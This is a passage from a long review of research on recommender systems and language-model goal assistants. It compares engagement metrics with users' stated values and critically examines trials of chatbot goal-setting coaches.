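Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this problem to a party where a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

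Their model divides a viewer into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as what she really wants. It uses four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is the value of what she could otherwise do in that time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that she watches another one regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

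On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items. The impulsive self then keeps her watching for another p/(1 − p), which give her nothing and cost her W each. This gives:

items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self stays away from the platform altogether. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, making the content more moreish has these effects:

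| p | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that sees only how much a user watches would keep raising p, the moreishness of its items, until she watched 15 items and got no benefit from the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever moreishness is the only thing that changes. If the platform raised p slightly more, she would quit, even though in all the earlier data she watched more as p rose.

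Better content can produce the same viewing figures. If p is 0 and q rises to 0.9, she again watches ten items on average, but her net benefit is 20 instead of 5. The platform can't distinguish these two cases by the length of her sessions. Correcting for item duration wouldn't help, because every item in the model takes the same time to watch.

Maximising viewing can also fail when viewers don't act on impulse. A long series of instructional videos may keep someone watching longer than one short video that answers her question. But if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising viewing comes close to maximising benefit. So whether viewing is a good proxy depends on the content available.

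In one version of the model, content that is more moreish is also more valuable, and the best choice for the viewer can include some of it. The model assumes that she can foresee how a visit will go. A viewer who underestimates how easily videos hook her might keep coming back even when the visits leave her worse off.

### Why better prediction may not help

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) uses "functional misalignment" to mean a mismatch between the behaviour that systems predict and the human goals those predictions are supposed to serve. Lerman attributes it to three mechanisms. First, quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so they dominate the data. Second, the system's choices affect what people do next, which becomes new data. Third, across millions of users, these feedback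 loops can produce unintended effects, such as political hostility.

Some direct evidence supports the second mechanism. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) describes an audit with simulated viewers. Differences in watch time of 3 to 60 seconds led to large and persistent differences in later recommendations. The effect was smaller for narrow topics, and trending videos may have influenced the results.

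Lerman concludes that more behavioural data and more accurate predictions won't solve the problem. In the example above, a platform that predicted viewing better would find the 15-item session sooner. But the conclusion is too broad if it covers every kind of behavioural data, because a platform could also track how many people visit, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out. If sessions get longer while fewer people come back, the content is probably becoming more moreish.

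Lerman's paper is a theoretical argument and reports no new experiment. Its wider claims about society are less certain than the mismatch, and Lerman acknowledges that researchers still debate whether social media causes poor mental health.

### The case for behavioural measures

Platforms have good reasons to use behavioural data. It is plentiful, and Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that surveys yield orders of magnitude less data. It also arrives quickly: within a day, Kuaishou could detect a change of less than 1%, which would be very difficult with a questionnaire that few people answer.

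Behaviour is also fairly hard to fake, because watching a lecture takes more time than claiming to enjoy one. This was part of the case for replacing views with watch time, since a misleading thumbnail can get someone to click more easily than it can get them to watch for five minutes. The protection is limited because software can imitate a viewer's watch time, which the YouTube Shorts audit relied on.

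These advantages make behaviour a useful guide to what holds people's attention, and for many videos that may be close enough to what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking this with a small number of satisfaction surveys. If people report more satisfaction after longer sessions, the platform has some reason to trust its viewing data. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also moreish, and the platform might do better to help people stop.

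## Feeds ranked by what users say they value

Platforms can use survey answers to rank content as well as to check their viewing figures. If the woman with the novel says she wants more Spanish lessons and fewer celebrity interviews, a feed built on her answers would show her the lessons, even though the interviews hold her attention better. Most researchers who study how to align recommender systems with human values favour some version of this approach.

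Stray and colleagues describe how companies already deal with problems such as clickbait. Once a company notices the problem, it collects labelled examples, trains a model to recognise more of it, and ranks it lower. This has worked for several problems, but companies deal with them one at a time, often after they have become widespread, and tend to notice the ones that affect their own designers. Fixing one problem can also cause another, since ranking by time spent instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but make an app more addictive.

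### Four proposals from 2021

Stray and colleagues proposed four ways to learn what people value more directly: better measures, participation, interactive learning and informed judgement.

Better measures could come from the well-being surveys that governments already use. In the essay for Partnership on AI, Stray gives the core question of many such surveys: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Passing moods have little effect on the answers, but a few more Spanish lessons will have little effect too, so the question is hard to use for ranking. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a report on a workshop with experts from seven large platforms, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) conclude that changes to ranking seldom affect well-being or overall satisfaction enough for a typical experiment to detect.

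Participation gives people a say in the rules of a system that affects them. In one project, the drivers, donors, recipients and staff of a volunteer food delivery service each helped build a model of their own priorities, such as how to trade efficiency against fairness. The system then counted each model's ranking as that person's vote, using a Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. The resulting system distributed food better, and people considered it fair.

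Other designers leave the choice of values to the publisher. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that shifts a news recommender's mix of topics towards a target. On past data from a Danish newspaper, shifting towards the editors' own mix improved predictions of what readers would click, while shifting towards equal shares of every topic generally made them worse.

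A goal recommender usually serves one person, so it has little need for voting. But its users could still help choose the ranking rule, which the 2022 application didn't let them do.

For interactive learning, Stray and colleagues point to Inverse Reward Design, a 2017 method that treats a designer's written objective as evidence of what she wanted in the situations she had in mind, not as the complete goal. If she had tested points per hour only on lists of household chores, a system built on this idea would treat the formula as uncertain for a list that included a 2,000-hour novel, and could ask the user before ranking anything.

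Their example of informed judgement is the monthly review described earlier, and some technology companies already use versions of it.

Stray and colleagues didn't test any of these ideas themselves. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) later expanded the argument into a long catalogue of values and ways to measure and design for them.

### From a survey answer to a ranking

In one of the better-documented attempts to rank by survey answers, Facebook asked a panel of thousands of people which content they had found most meaningful, trained a model to predict "meaningful social interactions", and from early 2018 used the predictions to rank its news feed. The company reasoned that interacting with people we care about is good for our well-being.

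This puts several steps between the goal and the ranking, and each could introduce an error. Facebook used meaningful interaction as a proxy for well-being, a panel's answers as a measure of meaningful interaction, and a prediction in place of those answers. The Partnership on AI essay identifies the lack of any public evaluation as the main weakness, since nobody outside the company could tell whether well-being had improved. Facebook reported that a related change to its video product had cut time on the site by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. That suggests the objective had really changed, but people who spend less time on Facebook aren't necessarily better off.

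The new ranking also favoured posts that started conversations, including angry arguments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, in 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

An item-level survey asks about one post or video, for example "Is this post worth your time?" Platforms show these surveys for only a small fraction of views, so they have to predict the rest of the answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys, and one reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. At that level, a post whose predicted answer is two standard deviations above average will get real answers only about 0.4 standard deviations above average. Some of this gap is probably unavoidable, because the same person might answer differently tomorrow.

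Weak predictions can still help a platform choose among thousands of posts, and Cunningham and colleagues found evidence that ranking posts by survey answers as well as engagement brings more users back. Surveys also have an advantage over clicks because platforms show them at random, whereas a small group of very active users does much of the clicking. But a feed "based on surveys" relies mostly on models' predictions of what people would have answered, and the models base those predictions partly on engagement.

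Another difficulty is that companies usually test a change for a week or two, and its benefits may take longer to appear. When YouTube lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in a comparison group after three months. YouTube was using a quality score, but a company testing a survey-based ranking could just as easily give up too soon.

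### Scoring posts by the values they express

A platform could instead ask people about their general values and work out which posts fit those values. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values. The theory arranges these values, which include achievement, caring, tradition and pleasure, in a circle where neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones tend to conflict.

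GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, scores each post on every value, from 0 if the post doesn't support the value to 6 if it strongly expresses it. The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more). The system multiplies each score by that value's weight, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals first. Tied posts stay in the platform's original order.

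Suppose the woman sets achievement to 1, caring to 0.5 and pleasure to −0.5, and leaves the rest at 0. With invented scores, four posts might rank like this:

| Post | Achievement | Caring | Pleasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist celebrates winning a prize | 6 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| A friend raises money for a sick neighbour | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| A teacher explains how to plot a chapter | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
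| A dog rides a skateboard | 0 | 0 | 5 | −2.5 |

The feed ranks the post about the prize first, although the lesson on plotting would probably do more for the user's own achievements. The scores measure which values a post expresses, which can be quite different from how reading it would affect her.

The scores seem to be a reasonable measure of expression. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 4,562 posts. GPT-4o's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a single rater's differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07. The model was therefore about as accurate as a person, though people often disagree by a full point on this task.

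The first experiment tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by a single value. The 141 participants, all American Twitter users, filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. For each of their top four values, they saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, both drawn from about 270 posts in their own Twitter feed. One showed the 20 posts that expressed the value most strongly, and the other showed Twitter's top 20. Participants identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy varied by value, and was about 90% for caring but only 47% for avoiding upsetting other people.

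In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Some could change only one, others up to five, and one group could change all 19. People who changed a single slider later recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one. Recognition dropped with the second slider, and adding more had little further effect.

Among people who could use every slider, the average correlation between the weights they set and their questionnaire answers was only 0.39. People's values in life are therefore an imperfect guide to what they want in their feeds. For example, someone may value achievement highly and still not want to read about other people's prizes.

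The feeds these people created had an average rank correlation of 0.06 with Twitter's order, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. That conclusion is stronger than the figure supports, because a randomly shuffled feed would also have a correlation of about 0 with Twitter's order. Both experiments measured whether people could recognise a feed in a single session, not whether they preferred it, would keep using it or would be better off with it.

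### Stated preferences against engagement on Twitter

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected two sets of tweets for each user: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. For each tweet, users said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, and described the author's emotions and their own.

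The table gives the effect of the engagement ranking relative to the most recent tweets, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards political opponents in the tweets | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

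Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. Yet users barely preferred the tweets it selected overall, and they liked the political tweets it selected less than those in a simple list of recent tweets.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about 20, that the user most wanted to see. It contained more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed. It was also less partisan and hostile.

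However, nearly all the fall in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because the feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Each user may have wanted to hear less from people they disagreed with, but this could make political debate worse for everyone.

Users could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied, and the original feed ordered tied tweets at random. When Milli and colleagues put the less hostile tied tweets first instead, the feed contained much less hostility and no longer increased users' exposure to their own side.

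This third feed was exploratory, and nobody used it. The researchers could only reorder about 20 tweets, roughly half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A platform choosing from millions of tweets might find some from political opponents that users would be glad to read. The same users supplied both the preferences and the emotional ratings, so someone who disliked a tweet might have judged it angrier than it was. GPT-4's ratings of the tweets showed a similar pattern, which makes this less of a concern.

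### Ideals that people don't follow

Economists often trust people's behaviour more than their answers, because people may not act as they say they will and may say what they think a researcher wants to hear. The 2026 study by Kim and colleagues gives reasons to be careful with both kinds of evidence.

The study had 20 participants, all Americans aged 18 to 24. Each had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted similar content in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources but didn't engage with such posts any more than with the rest.

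The study can't establish how common this gap is, because Kim and colleagues deliberately excluded people who didn't have one. They also defined the gap generously, counting one if someone engaged with a low-quality post and gave that kind of post no more than one coin. Ten coins divided equally among eight posts is 1.25 each, so one coin is close to an average share, and someone who gives gossip one coin isn't contradicting herself by clicking on one piece of it.

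In interviews, the same 20 people arranged posts for a fictional user, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative. The feeds they made favoured reliable sources and mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as a ranking of the same posts by total engagement did, so the narrowing that Milli and colleagues found didn't appear. One likely reason is that participants were choosing for someone else while an interviewer listened, and people recommend balanced news to others more readily than they read it themselves.

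Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose because they were thinking like a company that wants to keep its users. The other two were clear and sincere about wanting a trustworthy feed, but their feeds didn't match that value because they couldn't tell which sources were reliable.

Even a clear gap can be hard to interpret. The woman might ask for lectures on plotting because she thinks a serious novelist would watch them. If she then never watches one, she may be neglecting her ambition, or she may have found that she learns more by writing.

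### Recommendations that cost the user something

A bad recommendation for a restaurant across town wastes far more of a user's time than a bad post. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) describes a recommender that estimates how much someone will enjoy an activity and subtracts the time and money needed to get there. It learns these estimates from users' feedback and makes no suggestion if no option passes its test.

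They tried two tests. One requires a minimum probability that the benefit will exceed the cost. The other limits expected regret, which is how far the suggestion is expected to fall short of the best activity available. The system then ranks the suggestions that pass as it usually would, using ratings, popularity and distance.

Uğurel and Yabe simulated 250 travellers in an artificial city. The recommenders learned from them for 59 days, and the results come from day 60:

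| System | Average net benefit | Trips with a net loss | Travellers worse off than with their own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | – |
| Usual ranking | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| Limit on regret | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

The usual ranking raised the average slightly but harmed 43.8% of travellers, nearly as many as it helped. The limit on regret did better on every measure. Uğurel and Yabe write that their approach closed about two-thirds of the gap between the usual ranking and perfect knowledge and cut the share of people harmed by roughly 30%, but their own figures give about 53% and 21%.

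The travellers were all simulated, and their satisfaction followed the same kind of formula that the recommender was trying to estimate. Real people's satisfaction may not follow such a formula. The results show that the method can work if its assumptions hold.

Subtracting the value of the time spent is still relevant to goals, because it treats long ones very differently from dividing by hours. If an hour of the woman's time is worth 0.01 on her value scale, the novel has a net value of 100 − 20 = 80 and clearing the inbox has a net value of just under 1, whereas value per hour put the inbox first. The result depends on how much an hour is worth, though, and at 0.05 the novel's net value falls to zero.

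### What carries over to goals

Sparse survey data is much less of a problem when ranking goals. A video platform has to guess what people would say about millions of items, but someone with five goals can rate them all in a few minutes. The 2022 assistant had all these answers and still did worse than random choice because of how it combined them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues add up weighted scores, and Milli and colleagues sort by the answers directly. If either had divided by reading time, short posts would have ranked highest whatever people said they valued.

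The wording of the question matters for goals as much as for feeds. Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like the one in front of them, which is very close to the decision a feed makes. The 2022 application asked how valuable each goal was compared with a life goal, and used the answers to decide what to work on first. But someone can say, without contradicting herself, that her novel matters most and that she should renovate the kitchen this month.

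The gap between people's ideals and their habits may be harder to detect with goals than with feeds. A platform can compare what people request with what they watch, but a new goal assistant has only the goals they list. People may list goals they feel they ought to have, and adding even an ambitious one like "write a novel" takes little effort.

A developer could easily adapt the recognition test from the value-ranking experiments by showing users two unlabelled orderings of their goals, one from the assistant and one random, and asking which better reflects the values they entered. In 2022, this test might have exposed the problem that did not show up in satisfaction scores.

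## Language-model assistants that suggest or write goals

The 2022 assistant could rank a list of goals but couldn't discuss them. Newer assistants use language models, which can question a goal, reword it or write one from scratch. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) names several commercial products with such features, including the productivity apps Notion and Motion and the coaching service BetterUp.

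None of the systems in the recent studies divides a goal's value by the hours it takes. Researchers mostly judge these systems by whether each goal is specific, can be measured and has a deadline.

### What counts as a well-formed goal

The usual checklist for goals is SMART, which George Doran proposed to managers in 1981. In its common modern version, a goal should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. This overlaps with the goal-setting theory of the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who hold that specific, challenging goals improve performance if people are committed to them.

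Form is easy to score because a rater needs only the text of the goal. Schimpf and colleagues give a goal up to two points for its time frame and up to two for its measurable outcome. By their criteria, some of the goals of the woman with the novel might score like this:

| Goal | Time frame | Outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a novel | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Write a novel sometime next year | 1 | 1 | 2 |
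| Finish an 80,000-word draft by 1 December 2028 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Scan 200 family photographs by 1 December | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The novel draft and the photographs both get full marks. So unlike value per hour, this score doesn't favour small goals by construction, but it doesn't measure how much a goal matters. It is also much easier to set a believable finish date for the photographs, and a rater who applies the full SMART checklist might mark the novel down as hard to achieve.

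Three experiments from 2026 tested how language-model assistants affect people's goals. All three were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their main hypotheses before collecting data.

### Five chatbots and a checklist

Schimpf and colleagues ran their trial in the UK in December 2024. Each of the 543 participants set one goal and made an if–then plan for it, such as "If I come home from work on Monday, then I'll write at the kitchen table for an hour."

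They did this with one of five chatbots. The basic one sent two fixed messages explaining what makes a good goal and a good plan. The second gave scripted guidance one step at a time. The other three added GPT-4o to the guidance. Of these three, one offered three tailored suggestions at each step, one gave feedback by asking about missing details, and one did both.

| Chatbot | Specificity (0–4) | Plan quality (0–4) | Perceived difficulty (1–5) | Commitment (1–5) |
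|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2.15 | 0.85 | 3.75 | 4.22 |
| Guidance | 2.74 | 2.11 | 3.55 | 4.06 |
| Guidance and suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.40 | 3.93 |
| Guidance and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.71 | 3.96 |
| All three | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 3.96 |

Guidance improved both goals and plans, and feedback improved them further. Guidance with suggestions worked no better than guidance alone, although a model newer than GPT-4o might make better suggestions.

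The large effect of feedback isn't surprising, because the feedback chatbot had instructions to keep asking questions until the goal had a clear date and a measurable outcome, and the raters then scored the goal on those same two things. The result shows that GPT-4o could apply a checklist reliably, which is useful, but not that the goals were better in any way the checklist leaves out.

No chatbot raised commitment above the level in the basic group, and the full version probably lowered it. The paper reports the difference between the full and basic groups as 0.10 points in the main text (not significant, p = 0.127) but 0.24 points in the appendix (significant, p = 0.005). The group averages differ by 0.26 points, which is closer to the appendix figure. People who used the full chatbot also reported a weaker intention to act than people who used the basic one.

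One explanation from Schimpf and colleagues is that making a goal specific shows people how much work it involves. Their lower commitment might be more realistic. If the woman learns that her novel will take ten hours a week for nearly four years, she may be right to hesitate. But this effect would probably discourage people from long goals more than from short ones, since a detailed plan for the photographs shows only ten hours of work.

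### An AI coach against a questionnaire

Better wording matters only if it helps people make progress on their goals, which the five-chatbot trial could not measure because it ended before anyone had started. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) asked 517 employed adults, mostly in the UK and the United States, to each set three career goals for the coming month, then checked on them after two weeks.

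One group typed in their goals. Another first answered written questions about their career, their priorities and the work that energised them. The third discussed similar topics with "Leon", a coach that ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet, in conversations that averaged 22 minutes.

Two weeks later, participants rated their progress on a seven-point scale. The averages were 3.02 with no support, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.45 with the coach. Participants who used the coach reported significantly more progress than those with no support (d = 0.33, p = 0.016), and the gain was about the size of the average effect of goal-setting programmes in an earlier meta-analysis. The coach's advantage over the questionnaire was not significant (d = 0.08), and neither was the questionnaire's advantage over no support (d = 0.24, p = 0.076), so the trial doesn't establish that only the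 coach works.

However, participants clearly preferred the coach, rating their likelihood of recommending it at 6.8 out of 10, compared with 5.5 for the questionnaire. As in 2022, how much people liked an assistant was a poor predictor of what it achieved.

The final analysis includes only 323 participants. Of the 84 people who abandoned the first session, 53 were in the questionnaire group, where the app required them to spend at least 20 minutes. Those who stayed in that group may have been unusually patient, which would make the questionnaire look better than it is. The paper is a preprint and hasn't been peer reviewed.

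Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné credit the coach's benefit to social accountability, the feeling of having to answer to someone. Their evidence is a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Coach users felt more accountable than questionnaire users, and the estimated gain in progress from this was 0.15 points. But the total difference in progress between those two groups was only 0.11 points and wasn't significant. The coach did help compared with no support, but the effect through accountability wasn't significant in that comparison. After two weeks, the coach group no longer felt significantly more accountable than the questionnaire group.

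The trial also measured self-concordance, or how well a goal fits the person. Participants rated four reasons for pursuing each goal. The researchers added the scores for enjoyment and personal importance and subtracted those for guilt and outside pressure. Self-concordance didn't differ between the three groups and had almost no correlation with progress (−0.07). This gives little support to the idea that people advance faster on goals that suit them. However, everyone had chosen their own goals, and personal fit may matter more over the years it takes to write a novel than over two weeks.

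A goal's specificity was only a slightly better predictor of progress. The coach's goals averaged 2.04 out of 4 for specificity, compared with 0.85 for the questionnaire and 0.75 for no support. The correlation between specificity and progress was 0.14, so specificity accounted for about 2% of the variation in progress. It wasn't a significant predictor once the researchers included accountability, self-concordance and group. A language model scored the goals and no human checked the scores, so these figures are rough.

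The coach, Leon, also changed what people's goals were about. About 40% of the goals in the coach group were unrelated to careers, compared with 13% in the no-support group and 11% in the questionnaire group, and the most common of these concerned fitness and health. Leon was instructed to help with career goals but to follow users who cared more about something else. A conversation can therefore bring out goals that a form about careers would miss. Coach users who set these other goals made about as much progress as those who set career goals.

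### Goals that the model writes

In both of those trials, people still decided what they wanted, but Chi and colleagues tested having the model write the goals. In early 2026 they asked 470 American adults to write at least 100 words about their past year. Half then wrote three SMART goals of their own. The other half received three goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections, and copied them out word for word so that both groups did some typing.

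| Measure | Self-written | Model-written | Size of difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART score (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 | 2.26 |
| Psychological ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| Importance (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Confidence in achieving the goal (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
| Perceived difficulty (1–7) | 4.66 | 4.09 | 0.41 |

The model's goals scored much higher on the SMART criteria, but people cared about them much less. Psychological ownership, the feeling that a goal is one's own, fell the most. A second language model gave the SMART scores, but human raters who judged 90 of the goals found a gap at least as large.

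The difference carried over into reported behaviour. Of the 332 participants who returned two weeks later, 72.8% of those with self-written goals said they had taken at least one concrete action on two or more of them, compared with 46.6% of those with model-written goals. Participants also remembered self-written goals more accurately, even though the model-written ones contained more numbers and deadlines.

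This is strong evidence that handing the whole job to a model reduces motivation, but weaker evidence about why. Chi and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of authorship, but the model picked its group's goals as well as writing them. Someone might be happy with GPT-5.2's wording of a goal she had picked herself.

The prompt asked for three SMART goals in "different domains or themes" but didn't ask what mattered most to the person, so it gave the model little help in choosing well. Suppose a woman's reflection is mostly about her unfinished novel, with a line about her sore knee and another about the state of her kitchen. The model would probably give her one goal on each, while she could have written three about the novel. A group that chose its own subjects and left only the wording to the model would have separated the effect of the model's choice of subjects from the effect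 of its wording.

Some of the gap in action may also come from existing habits. A person who already swims on Tuesdays can write a swimming goal and truthfully report acting on it two weeks later. The researchers excluded anyone who had already set New Year's resolutions, but that wouldn't exclude people with existing routines.

### Is ownership the cause?

Chi and colleagues argue that the loss of ownership explains the loss of motivation. In their mediation analyses, it accounts for between 84% and 108% of the effects on commitment, importance and confidence. (A figure above 100% means that the rest of the effect runs slightly the other way.)

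These percentages are not decisive, because the researchers randomly assigned people to a source of goals but couldn't randomly assign a feeling of ownership. Participants also answered all these questions in one sitting, and the questions overlap. One ownership item is "I feel like these are *my* goals", and the importance item is "I feel that this goal reflects what I truly want". If GPT-5.2 gives the woman a goal of jogging three times a week and she hates jogging, she will rate both items low. The badly chosen goal would then cause both low ownership and low commitment.

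The follow-up provides a better test because the ownership ratings came two weeks before the reports of action. Chi and colleagues call the causal direction unambiguous. The order shows that acting on a goal didn't produce the earlier feeling of ownership, but a badly chosen goal could still have lowered both ownership and action. Ownership also accounted for only 32% of the effect on action. The estimate for that part was 0.41, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.81, which barely excludes zero.

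They also report that SMART scores explained none of the gaps in ownership, commitment, importance or confidence. Nearly all the model's goals scored close to the maximum, with a standard deviation of 0.14 compared with 0.60 for self-written goals. This limited the test, which depended almost entirely on differences among the self-written goals.

The loss was larger for people with lower self-efficacy, a general confidence in one's ability to do what one sets out to do. Chi and colleagues estimate that lower ownership reduced commitment by 1.57 points for people one standard deviation below average in self-efficacy and by 1.01 points for people one standard deviation above. They see a paradox in this, because people who doubt themselves are also the most likely to ask an AI for help.

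The evidence for both halves of the paradox is limited. Self-efficacy explained only another 1.5% of the variation in ownership and 0.7% in commitment. The experiment also assigned people to the model, so it couldn't show who would have asked for its help, and that claim rests on earlier research into self-efficacy. Even so, hesitant users may lose the most when a designer tries to spare them the effort of setting a goal.

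The other experiments suggest that choosing a goal yourself may matter more than writing it yourself. When people picked their own goals and a chatbot helped with the details, commitment fell by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in one trial and didn't differ significantly in the other. In the 2022 experiment, users had written every goal on their lists, but those whose goal was picked by a computer were less motivated than those who picked their own. This evidence is only tentative because the experiments' samples, models and questions differ so much.

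### Systems that work with larger goals

A goal of 30 to 50 words with a deadline, the format in the experiment by Chi and colleagues, poorly describes what someone wants from life. Tempo, the program from Sapkota and colleagues, infers long-term aims from screenshots and sorts what it observes into four levels. The lowest level consists of single operations, such as a search or a message. Tempo groups these into actions, then activities, and then "strivings", the psychologist Robert Emmons's term for pursuits that people keep returning to.

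For example, over several days one of the researchers watched classical concerts, ordered food, looked into health-monitoring services for his family and followed election news from home. Tempo grouped much of this under managing homesickness, and placed that under a broader striving to preserve his cultural identity and family ties while living abroad.

Fourteen people used Tempo for a week. They rated the accuracy of its strivings at 1.25 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3, and 80% of the ratings were 1 or higher. The strivings were better when Tempo also had users' self-descriptions, and the full set was more representative when Tempo used the hierarchy. Sapkota and colleagues note that only a longer trial could show whether the strivings remain stable over months.

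This structure could help with the problem of small goals. A ten-minute email to an editor and a thousand hours of drafting would both belong to the same striving, so the email would count towards the novel instead of competing with it. A striving also has no finishing point, so its points can't be divided by the hours needed to complete it.

But Tempo learns mainly from what people do on their computers. If the woman hasn't opened her manuscript all week, the screenshots will mostly show email. She can correct this through her self-description or by editing the result, but a recommender that ranked strivings by screen time would put her inbox first again.

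*GROW* (Shah, Lalwani and Salam, 2026) describes a chatbot coach for university students that draws on Acceptance and Commitment Therapy, which encourages people to act on their values even when they have difficult thoughts or feelings. The coach first asks students what matters to them in areas such as education, relationships and health, then helps them turn their answers into SMART goals. It links the goals to their calendars and sends reminders.

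Students can revise, pause or extend a goal as their circumstances change, and GROW adjusts the goal's scope, timing or strategy when they report difficulty. This flexibility also allows goals to shrink. If the woman misses her target every week and accepts a smaller one each time, she could end up with a record of success after writing only two pages of her novel.

Shah and colleagues interviewed psychologists and university staff about the system, then gave it to 30 undergraduates for a week. They wanted to know how students experience and use such a coach. A week is too short to show whether its goals get larger or smaller.

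### Do these assistants favour small goals?

None of the three experiments tests for a bias towards small goals, and the studies of Tempo and GROW had other aims. Nobody asked participants how many hours their goals would take, and no model had to choose between a large goal and a small one.

Perceived difficulty, the nearest measure, gives some reason for concern. In the study by Chi and colleagues, participants rated the model's goals as easier than other participants rated their own. Goals with higher SMART scores tended to seem easier, and this accounted for about 84% of the difference in ratings.

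In the five-chatbot trial, average goal difficulty was lowest in the two groups whose chatbots made suggestions. The group with guidance and suggestions was about 0.4 standard deviations below the basic group. Schimpf and colleagues had predicted that difficulty would rise and tested only for increases, so they reported no effect. A two-sided test would have shown that goals set with the full chatbot were significantly easier than those set with guidance and feedback alone (p about 0.01, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). In the coaching trial, difficulty didn't differ significantly between groups.

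A goal can become easier without getting smaller. Good suggestions might make a novel seem more manageable without shortening it, which would be a benefit.

The instructions in the five-chatbot trial lean towards the short term. The suggestion chatbot used GPT-4o to generate more challenging versions of a goal, with a prompt that included the instruction that the most challenging one "should be today" and allowed a shorter time frame as a way to add challenge. All five chatbots also distinguished learning goals from performance goals, and the basic chatbot's message advised people facing a new and complex task to start with a learning goal, such as identifying three swimming techniques by Monday. A first-time novelist who followed this advice might start by identifying three ways to plot a chapter, which is a sensible first step but takes only an afternoon.

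Measuring success by counting completed goals could add to the problem, because it favours small ones. In the coaching trial, one of the three progress questions asked people after only two weeks whether they felt they had achieved their goal. Chi and colleagues asked whether someone had taken at least one concrete action, which is fairer to long goals because writing a single page of the novel counts.

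Chi and colleagues could run a direct test with the data they already have. Their participants produced or received 1,410 goals, and independent raters who don't know who wrote each goal could estimate how many hours it would take.

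## Ways to repair a goal recommender

Language-model assistants can help people word their goals, but people still have to decide which goal to put first. A designer can improve software that helps with that decision by changing the numbers users enter, the rule that combines them, how strictly the software follows the rule, or how much of the choice it leaves to the user. Lieder and colleagues suggested several of these changes in 2022 but tested none of them, so most of the evidence comes from other settings.

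### Better estimates of value

An open-ended scale would remove the 2022 application's cap on values. The user could set her least valuable goal at 1 and give the others any number above it.

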